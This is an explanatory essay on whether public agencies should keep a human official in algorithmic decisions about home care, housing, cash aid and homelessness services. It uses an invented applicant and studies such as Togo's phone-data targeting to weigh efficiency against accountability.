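# Human review in the algorithmic allocation of public resources: efficiency and accountability

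## What is allocated by algorithm, and where can a person step in?

Governments allocate many scarce resources, such as hours of home care, subsidised flats, emergency cash and donated organs. An allocation algorithm is a procedure that decides, or recommends to an official, who gets such a resource and how much of it. It may be a page of fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists estimates that AI decisions can affect the lives of tens of millions of low-income Americans through food assistance, disability payments and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Some agencies keep an official who can change the algorithm's result, while others have removed that official or kept one who lacks the power to change it.

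### An application for home care

Ruth Harmer, an invented applicant aged 81, needs help at home. A nurse visits her and fills in a form on a tablet. The software gives Harmer six points for needing some help with bathing, four for dressing, five for her walking frame and three for mild memory loss, for a total of 18. Applicants need at least 10 points to qualify. Those who score 10 to 19 get six hours of care a week, and those who score 20 or more get twelve. A separate rule puts Harmer in the standard queue rather than the urgent one because her daughter lives with her. During the visit the nurse learns that the daughter is moving abroad next month, but the form has no place to record this.

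That visit led to three decisions. Eligibility is whether a person qualifies for help, and Harmer does. Priority is how soon the help arrives. Amount is how much of it she gets, which in her case is six hours. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. For example, Harmer's score may reflect her health fairly while her place in the queue is a mistake.

People can act on her case at seven points.

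| Point | Who acts, and when | What could change for Harmer |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | The nurse, during the visit | Choosing "cannot bathe alone" over "needs some help" would add three points, make 21 and bring twelve hours |
| Sign-off | A manager, who formally approves the result before it takes effect | Nothing, if the manager may only confirm that the form is complete |
| Override | An official with the power to replace the algorithm's result with another | More hours, or a move to the urgent queue |
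| Escalation | The nurse or manager, who sends an unusual case to a senior or specialist decision-maker | Whatever the specialist has the power to change |
| Internal review | Another official of the same agency, after Harmer challenges the decision | A corrected answer or score, and sometimes a new decision |
| Independent appeal | A tribunal or similar body outside the agency | A new decision, as far as the law lets the tribunal go |
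| Audit | Auditors, who examine many decisions together | Nothing directly, though they may find that the form misses carers who are about to leave |

In the strict sense, human review means that an official examines a case before the decision takes effect. The official may do this when signing off a decision, overriding it or handling an escalated case. Internal review comes afterwards and, despite its name, is the first stage of an appeal.

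Data entry looks clerical, but the nurse who picks between two boxes may have more influence over Harmer's care than the manager who signs. Some discretion survives there even when nobody may override. (Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to decide a case by judgment and not by fixed rule. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, apply to the caseworkers who have it the political scientist Michael Lipsky's phrase "street-level bureaucrats".)

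An agency can put a person at every one of these points and still leave Harmer with six hours. The nurse enters true answers and the manager signs. The specialist checks that the nurse ticked the right boxes, the internal reviewer confirms that 18 points earn six hours, and the tribunal finds that the agency followed its rules. None of them has the power to take the daughter's departure into account. The same thing happens in real systems. Australia's aged-care software shows assessors an override button, but My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) tells them not to use it to change a person's ongoing level of home support, and tells the officials who sign off not to approve such a change.

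So power is what to look for, and *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) defines oversight as "actual power to intercede" in how a system runs and what it decides. It distinguishes ways of involving a person in a single decision. An official may review a finished result and keep or change it, use the result as one aid to a personal judgment, or only supply information and leave the algorithm to decide. Harmer's nurse does the last of these.

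Reviewers who have the formal power to step in may also fail to use it. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that reviewers need time, training and support to resist it. Similarly, under data protection law, a decision is solely automated if an agency makes it without meaningful human involvement, so a person's signature alone may not change how the decision is classified.

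### What each kind of algorithm can explain

Harmer's programme runs on fixed rules. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) describes how policymakers set such rules. They choose which facts count as signs of need, divide each fact into categories, and set thresholds that turn categories into priority or entitlement. Similar point systems order the queues for public housing and liver transplants. Anyone who has the rules and Harmer's answers can redo the sum and see that she gets six hours because her total of 18 is below the threshold of 20. But fixed rules are rigid. The rule-based tools that Le and Espinoza examined used fewer than 25 indicators of need, while several of the predictive tools used more than 100.

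A correct reason for a refusal can still be useless to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model given the rules and the application cited only the assets. That reason was correct, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V encoded seven rule systems, three of them for US benefits, and checked every combination of facts they allow. In six of the seven, fixing any one reason was not enough in 95 to 100 per cent of the combinations with two or more reasons for refusal. These percentages are of possible cases, so they do not show what share of real applicants are in this position. Where the rules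 are fixed, agencies can avoid the problem by using software to compute every reason and then printing them all.

A statistical model finds which recorded facts went together with some outcome in past cases, then scores each new person on how likely that outcome is. According to Le and Espinoza, Los Angeles County scores the risk that a child in a maltreatment case will enter foster care, and sends more experienced caseworkers, faster, to the cases with high scores. Such a model can use far more information about a person than a points form can, but it provides less of a reason for the decision. An analyst may be able to tell Harmer which facts raised or lowered her score, but the decision rests on how people with records like hers tended to fare, so there is no rule she can say the agency misapplied. Le and Espinoza count this among the main weaknesses of predictive systems and say that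 decisions become harder to challenge as models become more complex.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read what the other two kinds cannot, such as a nurse's note about a daughter who is leaving. They will also write fluent reasons for any result, but those reasons are also generated text and may leave out what actually determined the result. The result itself may also change from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues had two language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability, and ran each model twice on the same questionnaires. Agreement between a model's two runs was between 0.03 and 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Both models were small, because the data could not leave a secure computer, and they are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit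 of how language models judge allocations, raises the wider concern that a model's judgments of fairness may depend on how someone happened to phrase the prompt.

An agency can also let fixed rules make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter explaining it. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on 210 refusals that each had two or more reasons. In 92 to 99 per cent of cases, the leading commercial models named enough facts that changing them would reverse the refusal, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for small open models. When refusals had four or more reasons, the leading models, run at a low-effort setting, averaged 84 per cent. One strong open model fell from 97 to 58 per cent when it had to explain refusals without seeing the rules. A model that writes these letters therefore needs to be given the rules, and preferably the computed list of reasons.

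### Wrong decisions when places are scarce

A wrong denial gives someone less help than they should have had, or none, and a wrong award gives help to someone who should not have had it. Who should have help depends on whether the standard is the programme's rules or its purpose. Harmer's six hours are correct under the rules, but they are probably a wrong denial if the programme exists to keep frail people safe at home. The agency's auditor would count no error in her case and the nurse would count one, so anyone who quotes an error rate has to choose which standard to use.

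When places are scarce, the two kinds of error are linked, because a place given to one person is unavailable to another. Suppose ten care places come free this month, with six people in the urgent queue and eight, including Harmer, in the standard queue. The six get places first, and the agency draws lots for the other four, so each of the eight has a 50 per cent chance. If an official moves Harmer to the urgent queue before the draw, she is sure of a place, and the other seven draw lots for the remaining three, which cuts each person's chance to about 43 per cent. On average, Harmer gains half a place and the seven lose half a place between them. If the official was right about her, the move corrected a wrong denial. If not, it was a wrong award, and it reduced the chances of people with a better claim, who never heard about it.

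Moon and Guha (2026) describe the general case in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose there are *B* places, *A* people in the groups ranked higher, and *n* people in the group where the places run out. Each member of that last group has a (*B* − *A*)/*n* chance of getting a place. Adding one person to a higher group lowers that chance by 1/*n* and doesn't affect the people already in the higher groups. If the agency instead reserves a fixed share of places for each group and doesn't transfer unused places between groups, growth in one group lowers only that group's chances. The allocation rule therefore determines in advance whose chances fall when an official makes an exception.

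Some public benefits are not scarce in this way because the law guarantees them to everyone who qualifies. Correcting a wrong denial then costs the treasury money but takes nobody else's place, so letting officials make exceptions is easier to justify than it is for a waiting list.

### Efficiency and accountability

People who praise an allocation algorithm as efficient may mean different things. Time is how long a person waits between applying and getting help. Cost is what the agency spends on making decisions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban find that agencies also cite lower spending on the benefits themselves, but giving people less care does not make a programme cheaper to run. Consistency means that the same facts bring the same result, whichever nurse makes the visit, though a consistent tool can still be wrong about everyone whose daughter is leaving.

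The remaining part is targeting, which means whether the resource reaches the people the programme exists for. That depends on who defines need. Nevada used to direct extra school funding by a formula based on income. Le and Espinoza report that when it switched to a system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating, the number who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000. That was sharper targeting if the money was meant for likely dropouts, but a cut if it was meant for poor children. Moon and Guha also caution about the slogan "doing more with less". If a programme has ten places, a better ranking changes who gets them but does not add more.

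Accountability has three parts. Someone must give reasons, the person affected can contest them, and a mistake gets put right.

The reasons have to come from an official or body that answers for the decision. Le and Espinoza fear that officials will instead present a cut in services as the impartial output of a "data-driven" system. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, also require an explanation of a benefits decision to be traceable to the law and fit for use in a legal challenge, not just readable. Contesting a decision is hard because the people who most need a correct one are also the "least equipped to challenge incorrect ones" (*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, 2026). Even a successful challenge may not change the result. If Harmer wins and the tribunal sends her application back through the same form, with the same answers,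 she will score 18 again.

None of this strictly requires a person to review the case before the decision takes effect. Fixed rules, a full list of reasons and a tribunal with real powers could supply all three parts. A manager's signature doesn't supply any of them if the manager has no power to change the decision. But Harmer's daughter leaves next month, and an appeal could take longer than that.

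### The dispute

People who want to remove the official argue that the budget is fixed, so every exception reduces someone else's care, and that without a common rule the exceptions go to applicants with a generous nurse or a persuasive relative. An algorithm gives all 18-point applicants the same answer, quickly and cheaply, and if the rules are public, voters can debate them. People who want to keep the official reply that no form can anticipate every applicant's circumstances, and that someone who can act on what the nurse heard prevents harm that an appeal would come too late to stop. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that when an automated system fails, it harms more people than a caseworker's misreading would, and the cause is harder to find and fix. Both arguments depend on a guess about how officials use their power. If reviewers with real power mostly catch wrong denials, removing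 them does harm that processing-time figures will not show. If they mostly approve results without scrutiny, or change them for the worse, people further down the queue are better off without them.

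## What is gained by taking staff out of the decision?

The case for removing officials is strongest in an emergency. Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, confirmed its first COVID-19 cases in early March 2020, and lockdowns soon stopped many people from working. On 8 April the government launched Novissi, a cash programme that required no face-to-face contact. Applicants dialled in from a basic mobile phone, and software checked their occupation and home region against the voter register. Those who qualified received about $10 every two weeks in a mobile money account. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.4 million attempts to register on the first day and about 510,000 people paid in the first phase. A hundred officials spending ten minutes on each of those recipients would have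 needed 106 working days, or about five months, which is longer than the three months the payments lasted.

Supporters of removing staff from the decision also expect lower costs, more consistent decisions and better targeting. The evidence is uneven, and much of it compares one algorithm with another rather than with an official.

### Delay from review and delay from shortage

After applying, people wait for an official to review their case and for a first payment or visit to become available. Removing the official shortens only the wait for review.

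Suppose Ruth Harmer's manager takes ten days to sign each form, and the agency then has a six-month queue that it serves in order of application. Without the signature, every applicant would join the queue ten days sooner, but care places would come free at the same rate, so Harmer's carer would arrive on the same day. The signature would delay her care only if a place stood empty while her form waited to be signed.

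Households can wait far longer to enter homeless services than software takes to assign them. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) used software to assign households in a large American metropolitan area to services. Once the predictions were ready, computing a week's assignments took 0.03 seconds on average, whereas the households had waited a mean of 228 days to enter a service. Faster decisions also cannot make up for a shortage of housing. According to *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022), Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people and only about 30,000 permanent housing units.

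When the law guarantees a payment to everyone who qualifies, staff review may account for the whole wait. Automatic approval, which Scotland uses for some payments, can then shorten the wait by as long as the review used to take. Novissi's first phase was close to such a guarantee, since it paid people who met a simple rule. A later phase for rural areas had money for only 29 per cent of the people living there, so most of the others were refused sooner.

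### The same answer for the same facts

An agency can measure consistency by giving the same file to two assessors, or running it through the same software twice, and counting how often the results differ. Fixed rules always give the same result, as does a statistical model that isn't retrained, but the small language models that Pokharel and colleagues tested did not. With human assessors, the result can depend on who visits, a problem that also arises in Australia's aged-care assessments.

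Researchers can also test a fixed rule before it affects anyone. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues ran several ways of choosing recipients on the same surveyed households and compared the results for men and women and for different ethnic groups. Their phone-based method was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men, and the largest imbalances came from choosing people by region. An agency would struggle to test the judgment of a hundred officials in this way before they started seeing applicants.

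However, the check covered only people with phone records. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. Registering took four attempts on average, and 28 per cent of those who tried never succeeded. The software applied the same rule to every record, but some people in equal need had no record to assess.

### How Togo ranked people by their phone use

Novissi's first rule favoured informal workers around the capital, who had lost their jobs but were not the poorest people in the country. For the rural phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the poorest places. Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had no information on wealth. So Aiken and colleagues built a ranking in two steps.

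Aiken and colleagues first estimated the average wealth of each of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. They used other researchers' estimates, made from satellite images, of the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country, and weighted them by population. The government then chose the 100 poorest cantons.

Then they ranked people within those cantons. In September 2020 interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers and completed 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used the answers to calculate scores on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how much a household consumes from facts such as what it owns. They matched each score to the subscriber's phone records and trained a model to find patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model could then score subscribers who had not been interviewed. People with scores below a cut-off received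 money if they registered and held a voter card from one of the 100 cantons.

Aiken and colleagues defined the people who should have been served as the poorest 29 per cent, because the budget could cover that share, and calculated what proportion of them each method would miss. They did this for the real rural programme and for a hypothetical nationwide one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, simulated national programme |
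|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Novissi's original occupation rule | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test for every household | No data | 37% |

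In the rural programme, the phone ranking reached 47 of every 100 people it should have reached, while choosing by area would have reached 33 or 39. That is a real gain for an emergency programme, but the ranking still missed more than half of them. The abstract gives the improvement over choosing by area as 4 to 21 per cent. This range is the relative reduction in the share of people missed, across both the rural programme and the national simulation. The 4 per cent comes from the simulation, where that share fell from 52 to 50 per cent.

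The last three rows of the table show three methods that could have been used nationally with a full social registry, a database with survey facts about every household. All three would have missed fewer poor people than the phone ranking did. Togo had no such registry and no time to build one, so the government could choose only among the cruder methods. Aiken and colleagues also warn that their proxy means test was freshly calibrated, and that such tests lose accuracy as they age. The phone method's precision also fell by 10 to 14 per cent when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, which removed most of its advantage over choosing by area.

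The study shows that one automatic method did better than others in a place where no agency could have interviewed everyone. None of the methods it compared had an official deciding cases, so the study cannot show whether an official with the power to correct the ranking would have improved or worsened it.

### When is a cruder ranking good enough?

Later research has come closer to comparing algorithms with human judgment. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households in Bangladesh for payments of $300: phone records, a proxy means test based on detailed surveys, and rankings by neighbours, who know things about a family that forms don't record. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective when a programme had to screen very many households to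 find the few it could pay.

An interview costs the same whether or not the household ends up receiving money. Novissi's rural phase had $4 million and 154,238 registrants. If each visit had cost a hypothetical $5, interviewing all of them would have used nearly a fifth of the budget. For a large grant to a few people in one district, visits would be a small expense and the extra accuracy would probably be worth it. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* estimates that phone-based selection would be the best choice for at most 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

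Togo was also a favourable place to predict wealth from phone data. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) did this in four countries and measured how closely predicted wealth matched surveyed wealth, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores were 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. Some of the difference comes from who was surveyed. The Afghan survey covered rural households in a single province, and it is harder to tell poor people apart when they live in similar ways.

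For emergency aid, the more worrying result is that the same models predicted food security at only 0.04 to 0.17, and income hardly at all. Phone use seems to reflect long-term poverty better than a recent loss of livelihood, but emergency programmes are often meant for people who have just lost their livelihoods.

Phone records can be used alongside surveys. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes an Afghan anti-poverty programme in which combining the two improved accuracy. A government might use the phone ranking to decide whom to pay in the first weeks of a crisis and send interviewers afterwards, though the interviews would bring staff back into the decision.

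### Matching homeless households to services

Kube, Das and Fowler tried to target homelessness services better without adding places. They used records from 75 agencies on households that had sought help, and considered four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing with intensive support, rental assistance, and one-off help to prevent homelessness. Providers had mostly helped eligible households on a first-come, first-served basis. The researchers trained a statistical model on 35 facts about each household, such as age, income and earlier calls to the homelessness hotline. The model estimated each household's chance of seeking help again within two years under each service it could have received, including those it did not get.

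Software then chose the assignment with the lowest expected number of returns. That number is the sum of *p*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>ij</sub> over all households and services, where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that household *i* returns after service *j*, and *x*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if it doesn't. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than actually entered it that week.

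An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Household A has a 20 per cent chance of returning after prevention help and a 25 per cent chance after shelter. For household B, the figures are 30 and 50 per cent. If A gets prevention and B gets shelter, the expected number of returns is 0.70. Swapping them reduces it to 0.55, because B's chance of returning falls by 20 percentage points while A's rises by only 5.

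For 10,043 households over 166 weeks, the model predicted 2,611 returns under the new assignment. Kube and colleagues compare this prediction with the 2,765 households that actually returned and report a fall of 5.57 per cent. The model predicted 2,855 returns under the original assignment, and comparing the two predictions gives a fall of 244, or about 8.5 per cent.

Many households were in household A's position. The new assignment raised the predicted risk for 21 per cent of households, lowered it for 35 per cent and left it unchanged for the rest. Households whose risk fell were more likely to be homeless already and to report a disability, and they had called the hotline more often. Those whose risk rose were more likely to still have a home but be at risk of losing it. They had higher incomes and more children (1.4 on average, against 0.5 in the group whose risk fell), and many were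 calling for the first time. The software moved some of these families from prevention into shelters to make room in prevention for people who would gain more from it.

Kube and colleagues then ran a version in which no household's predicted risk could rise by more than five percentage points. It kept most of the benefit, with 2,644 predicted returns, but 17 per cent of households still did worse, most of them only slightly. They also suggest letting workers override some assignments and studying their reasons to improve the model.

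All of these gains are model predictions, and no households were reassigned to test them. The model performed well on assignments that took place, but the gains depend on its predictions for assignments that did not. If caseworkers had steered certain families towards transitional housing because of something they noticed but never recorded, the model's estimate of the housing's effect may include differences that already existed between families. The software also selects assignments with low predicted risk, so it will tend to choose those where the prediction is too low, and the gains are then calculated from the same predictions.

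Even for the original assignment, the model overestimated returns by 90 households, more than a third of the predicted gain. A uniform error would cancel out of the comparison, but no one knows whether this one was uniform. An assignment is also often only a recommendation. In Los Angeles, for example, a landlord may refuse the person the system has matched to a flat. Measuring the gain would require a trial, such as one that used the software in randomly chosen weeks and the usual practice in the others, then counted returns two years later.

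Novissi's evidence is stronger because interviewers collected facts about real people to check the ranking against, but it does not measure outcomes either. For the rural programme, the standard of poverty in that check was a proxy means test, which captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in household consumption. Research on poverty maps has a similar limit. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests how well a map identifies the areas that surveys rank as poorest, but not whether households became better off.

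### The £45 billion claim

Claims about cost savings are based even less on measurement. In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services would bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials reached that figure by taking an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police and scaling it up to the whole public sector. About £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating work. The government gave no date for the savings and did not know how much the necessary investment would cost. Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, called the method "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

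The ministry told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025) inquiry that the estimate assumed all routine tasks could be automated. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the same inquiry that he did not know what a routine task was, and doubted that the government knew either. He also separated two benefits that the figure combines. If staff do more with the time they save, the public may get a better service, but the treasury gets money back only if the government employs fewer people or cuts investment. Departments' own efficiency plans added up to about £8 billion or £9 billion.

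By May 2026 a minister was calling the £45 billion figure "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). The following month *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, listed the "supposed" £45 billion under the heading of hype. The committee said such optimism undermined the government's credibility and demoralised civil servants. It also found that poor data on digital spending kept the government from making informed decisions.

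A newer official estimate is smaller but still isn't based on measured results. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) used a language model to score how far AI could take over each task in 200,000 civil service job descriptions. It estimates benefits of £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion is lower spending. The other £5.2 billion is productivity, which the framework equates with 5.2 million working hours. That works out at £1,000 an hour, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

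The framework also cites a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In the House of Commons letter *AI efficiencies* (2026), the chair of the Public Accounts Committee presumed that the saving was self-reported and asked whether the benefits would outweigh the costs of licences, training and security. Copilot helps staff with emails and documents, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of removing the official who decides a claim.

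There are few published measurements of staff time or processing time from before and after an agency automated an allocation decision. The framework's nearest examples concern enquiries. Citizens Advice Scotland cut the annual cost of answering them from £500,000 to under £30,000 and the wait from 24 hours to less than a minute. Faster answers would help someone who wants to know how to apply for home care, but answering enquiries does not determine how much care that person gets.

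Agencies could collect the missing figures, and the framework provides the formulas. The benefit of a shorter wait is the reduction in the average wait after automation, multiplied by the value of a day's access to the service. The benefit of better decisions is the reduction in the number of wrong ones, multiplied by the cost of redoing each or the harm each does. In the framework, the government accepts that automation may increase wrong decisions, in which case this benefit becomes a loss. Both formulas need figures from before automation, which agencies can't collect once the staff have gone.

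The standard measure of cost per transaction leaves out the cost of appeals. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and saves £10 on each by removing the reviewer. If 300 more people then appeal, at £400 a case, the extra appeals cost £120,000, which is more than the £100,000 saved, but the measured cost per transaction still falls by £10.

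## Why keep a person in the decision?

An agency that saves £10 a decision by removing the reviewer also loses whatever the reviewer contributed, and supporters of human review disagree about what that is. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count nine roles that lawmakers might want the reviewer to play, from catching errors to protecting jobs. They find that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. Yet human oversight has become a centrepiece of policy on government algorithms, as Green (2021) observes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Four arguments make up most of the case for keeping the reviewer.

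### Cases the rules did not foresee

Ruth Harmer's form has no box for her daughter's move abroad. No rule-writer can foresee every fact that matters, so supporters of human review conclude that someone must be allowed to depart from the rule.

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, distinguishes rules from standards. A rule fixes the result in advance for a given set of facts, while a standard leaves an official to judge each case. "Twelve hours of care for 20 points or more" is a rule, and "enough care to live safely at home" is a standard. Conventional software fixes results in advance, so an agency that automates a standard turns it into a rule. Citron would therefore automate only where consistency matters more than discretion, and never where a policy lets people plead extenuating circumstances. However, the difficulty and expense of coding give agencies a reason to choose policies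 that suit software. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies on these grounds.

The usual reply is that discretion also allows inconsistency and prejudice, since an official who can take the daughter's departure into account can also be swayed by an applicant's accent. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives an example from the American federal courts, where judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and one study found that a defendant could get six more months by drawing a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed,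 and sentencing is very different from home care, but the example shows that restoring discretion can make results less consistent for similar people.

Research on front-line officials gives another reason for doubt. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studies teachers, social workers and other public servants with substantial discretion. Overburdened staff cope by relying on routines and simplifications about clients, which can undermine the even-handed treatment that citizens expect, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the expanded thirtieth-anniversary edition. Lipsky traces their attitudes largely to their working conditions and doubts that better recruitment or training will be enough. Zacka (2018) describes a similar process, in which staff who cannot meet every demand of the job narrow their view of it, often unconsciously. An agency that removes such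 officials may lose less individual judgment than it thinks, but it could instead give them fewer cases.

Huq also objects that many benefit laws list the facts that count, so any other fact makes no legal difference, however sympathetic the official. If a fact ought to count, the agency should add it to the form, where it will help everyone in the same position. That would work for departing carers, who are common enough to justify a box on the form, but not for a circumstance that comes up once in 10,000 applications. Discretion is therefore most useful for rare facts with serious consequences, and only if the law gives the official a standard to apply.

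Language models complicate both sides of this argument. Unlike the software Citron and Huq had in mind, they can weigh the nurse's note against a standard. But their answers can vary from run to run, and inconsistency is also one of the faults of human discretion.

Whether a reviewer reduces mistakes overall depends partly on how accurate the algorithm already is. Suppose the algorithm decides 50 of 1,000 applications wrongly. A reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those, which is 30, but wrongly changes 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. The total rises from 50 mistakes to 58. If the algorithm had got 200 wrong, the same reviewer would have cut the total to 112. In general, review reduces mistakes only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the algorithm's error rate, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct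 decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. As algorithms improve, *e* falls, so a reviewer must wrongly change a smaller share of correct decisions to be of any help.

### Reasons and a hearing

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was once refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example for human review, the side opposed to his own.

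The principle behind it is that a government should not refuse or withdraw something essential without giving reasons and listening to the person's reply. American lawyers call this due process. One reason for it is practical, since Taylor knew things about herself that the agency did not. Another is respect, as many people think she deserved a hearing even if it would have changed nothing. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more they involved AI. But it mattered far more to people whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. An official working from a file bought from a third party may therefore reassure applicants less than an algorithm working from their own answers.

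Huq doubts that a human decision is always more respectful. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge them in a few minutes, and people on welfare already face stigma, so some may prefer an impersonal system. Huq offers this only as a possibility. An agency could test it by letting applicants choose between a human and an automated decision.

On the demand for reasons, Huq replies that governments give none for many of their decisions, and that the designers of an algorithm had reasons for building it as they did. This reply is weak in Taylor's case, because a good reason for running background checks would not have told her what her own check had found. The better reply is that software can now give reasons for individual decisions, at least where the rules are fixed, but Taylor also needed someone to listen to her answer.

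An appeal could provide that. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes involving people only at that stage, which would spare an agency from reviewing thousands of decisions that nobody disputes. But appeals take time. An agency can continue someone's existing care until the appeal ends, but Harmer is a new applicant and has no care to continue. If she won, the agency could not make up for the help with bathing she had missed, as it could for a cash payment by backdating it.

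Appeals also depend on who makes them, and Huq expects wealth, education and social class to predict who does. Huq imagines an undeserving "Elizabeth Taylor" who wins alongside the deserving Catherine. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's correct low grades raised. Huq uses this point against human review in general, but it is a stronger objection to appeals than to a check on every case, which also reaches people who would never complain.

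Huq considers a narrower scheme in which only people close to the cut-off could ask for a person to review their case. Harmer, who was two points short of the score for twelve hours, would probably qualify. Huq remains sceptical because the reviewer may still be wrong and the time might be better spent improving the algorithm.

Even a prompt appeal may do little good. Citron warns that some notices give too little detail to contest, and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. She proposes an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every step, training in automation bias, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the system. Cost is another obstacle. American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, and $20,000 for a software expert looks excessive in a dispute over $500. Citron would have courts also count the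 benefit to everyone else affected by the same fault. If there are 1,000 such people, the expert costs about $20 per person.

### Someone to answer for the result

A legislature can question an official, and an agency can discipline or dismiss one. Neither can do this to an algorithm, so if no person made the decision, nobody may answer for it. Writers on ethics call this a responsibility gap. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes *meaningful human control* as a way to bridge it. The idea concerns how much influence and awareness a person should have over an action. Crootof and colleagues set a demanding test that would hold the person responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

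Many officials would fail that test. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains that a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame for its failure. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and put off repairs.

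Blaming the operator can also leave the system's faults uncorrected. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors aboard the destroyer USS *John McCain*. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

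Neither case comes from a benefits office, but the manager who signs Harmer's form also has a visible role and little control. If Harmer falls while waiting for care, the agency can point to the manager's signature.

This reply defeats the case for a powerless sign-off, but it does not apply to an official who can change the result. The person who answers for a decision also does not have to handle individual cases. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also describes human-in-command, in which people determine at a high level how a system works. A director who approved the six-hour band could defend it before a legislature without ever having seen Harmer's form. But the director could not explain why nobody acted on what the nurse heard, unless someone had the job of acting on it.

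### One faulty rule, thousands of decisions

One coding mistake can harm everyone a rule covers, and Citron found that programmers routinely change rules when translating them into code. Food stamp applicants in Colorado's benefits system were asked whether they were beggars. The system also imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, contrary to federal and state law.

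Staff who see such cases can report them. Crootof and colleagues add that a person may be able to stop a system that has gone wrong. They also note that a person's slowness can help, because fewer decisions go out before someone notices the problem.

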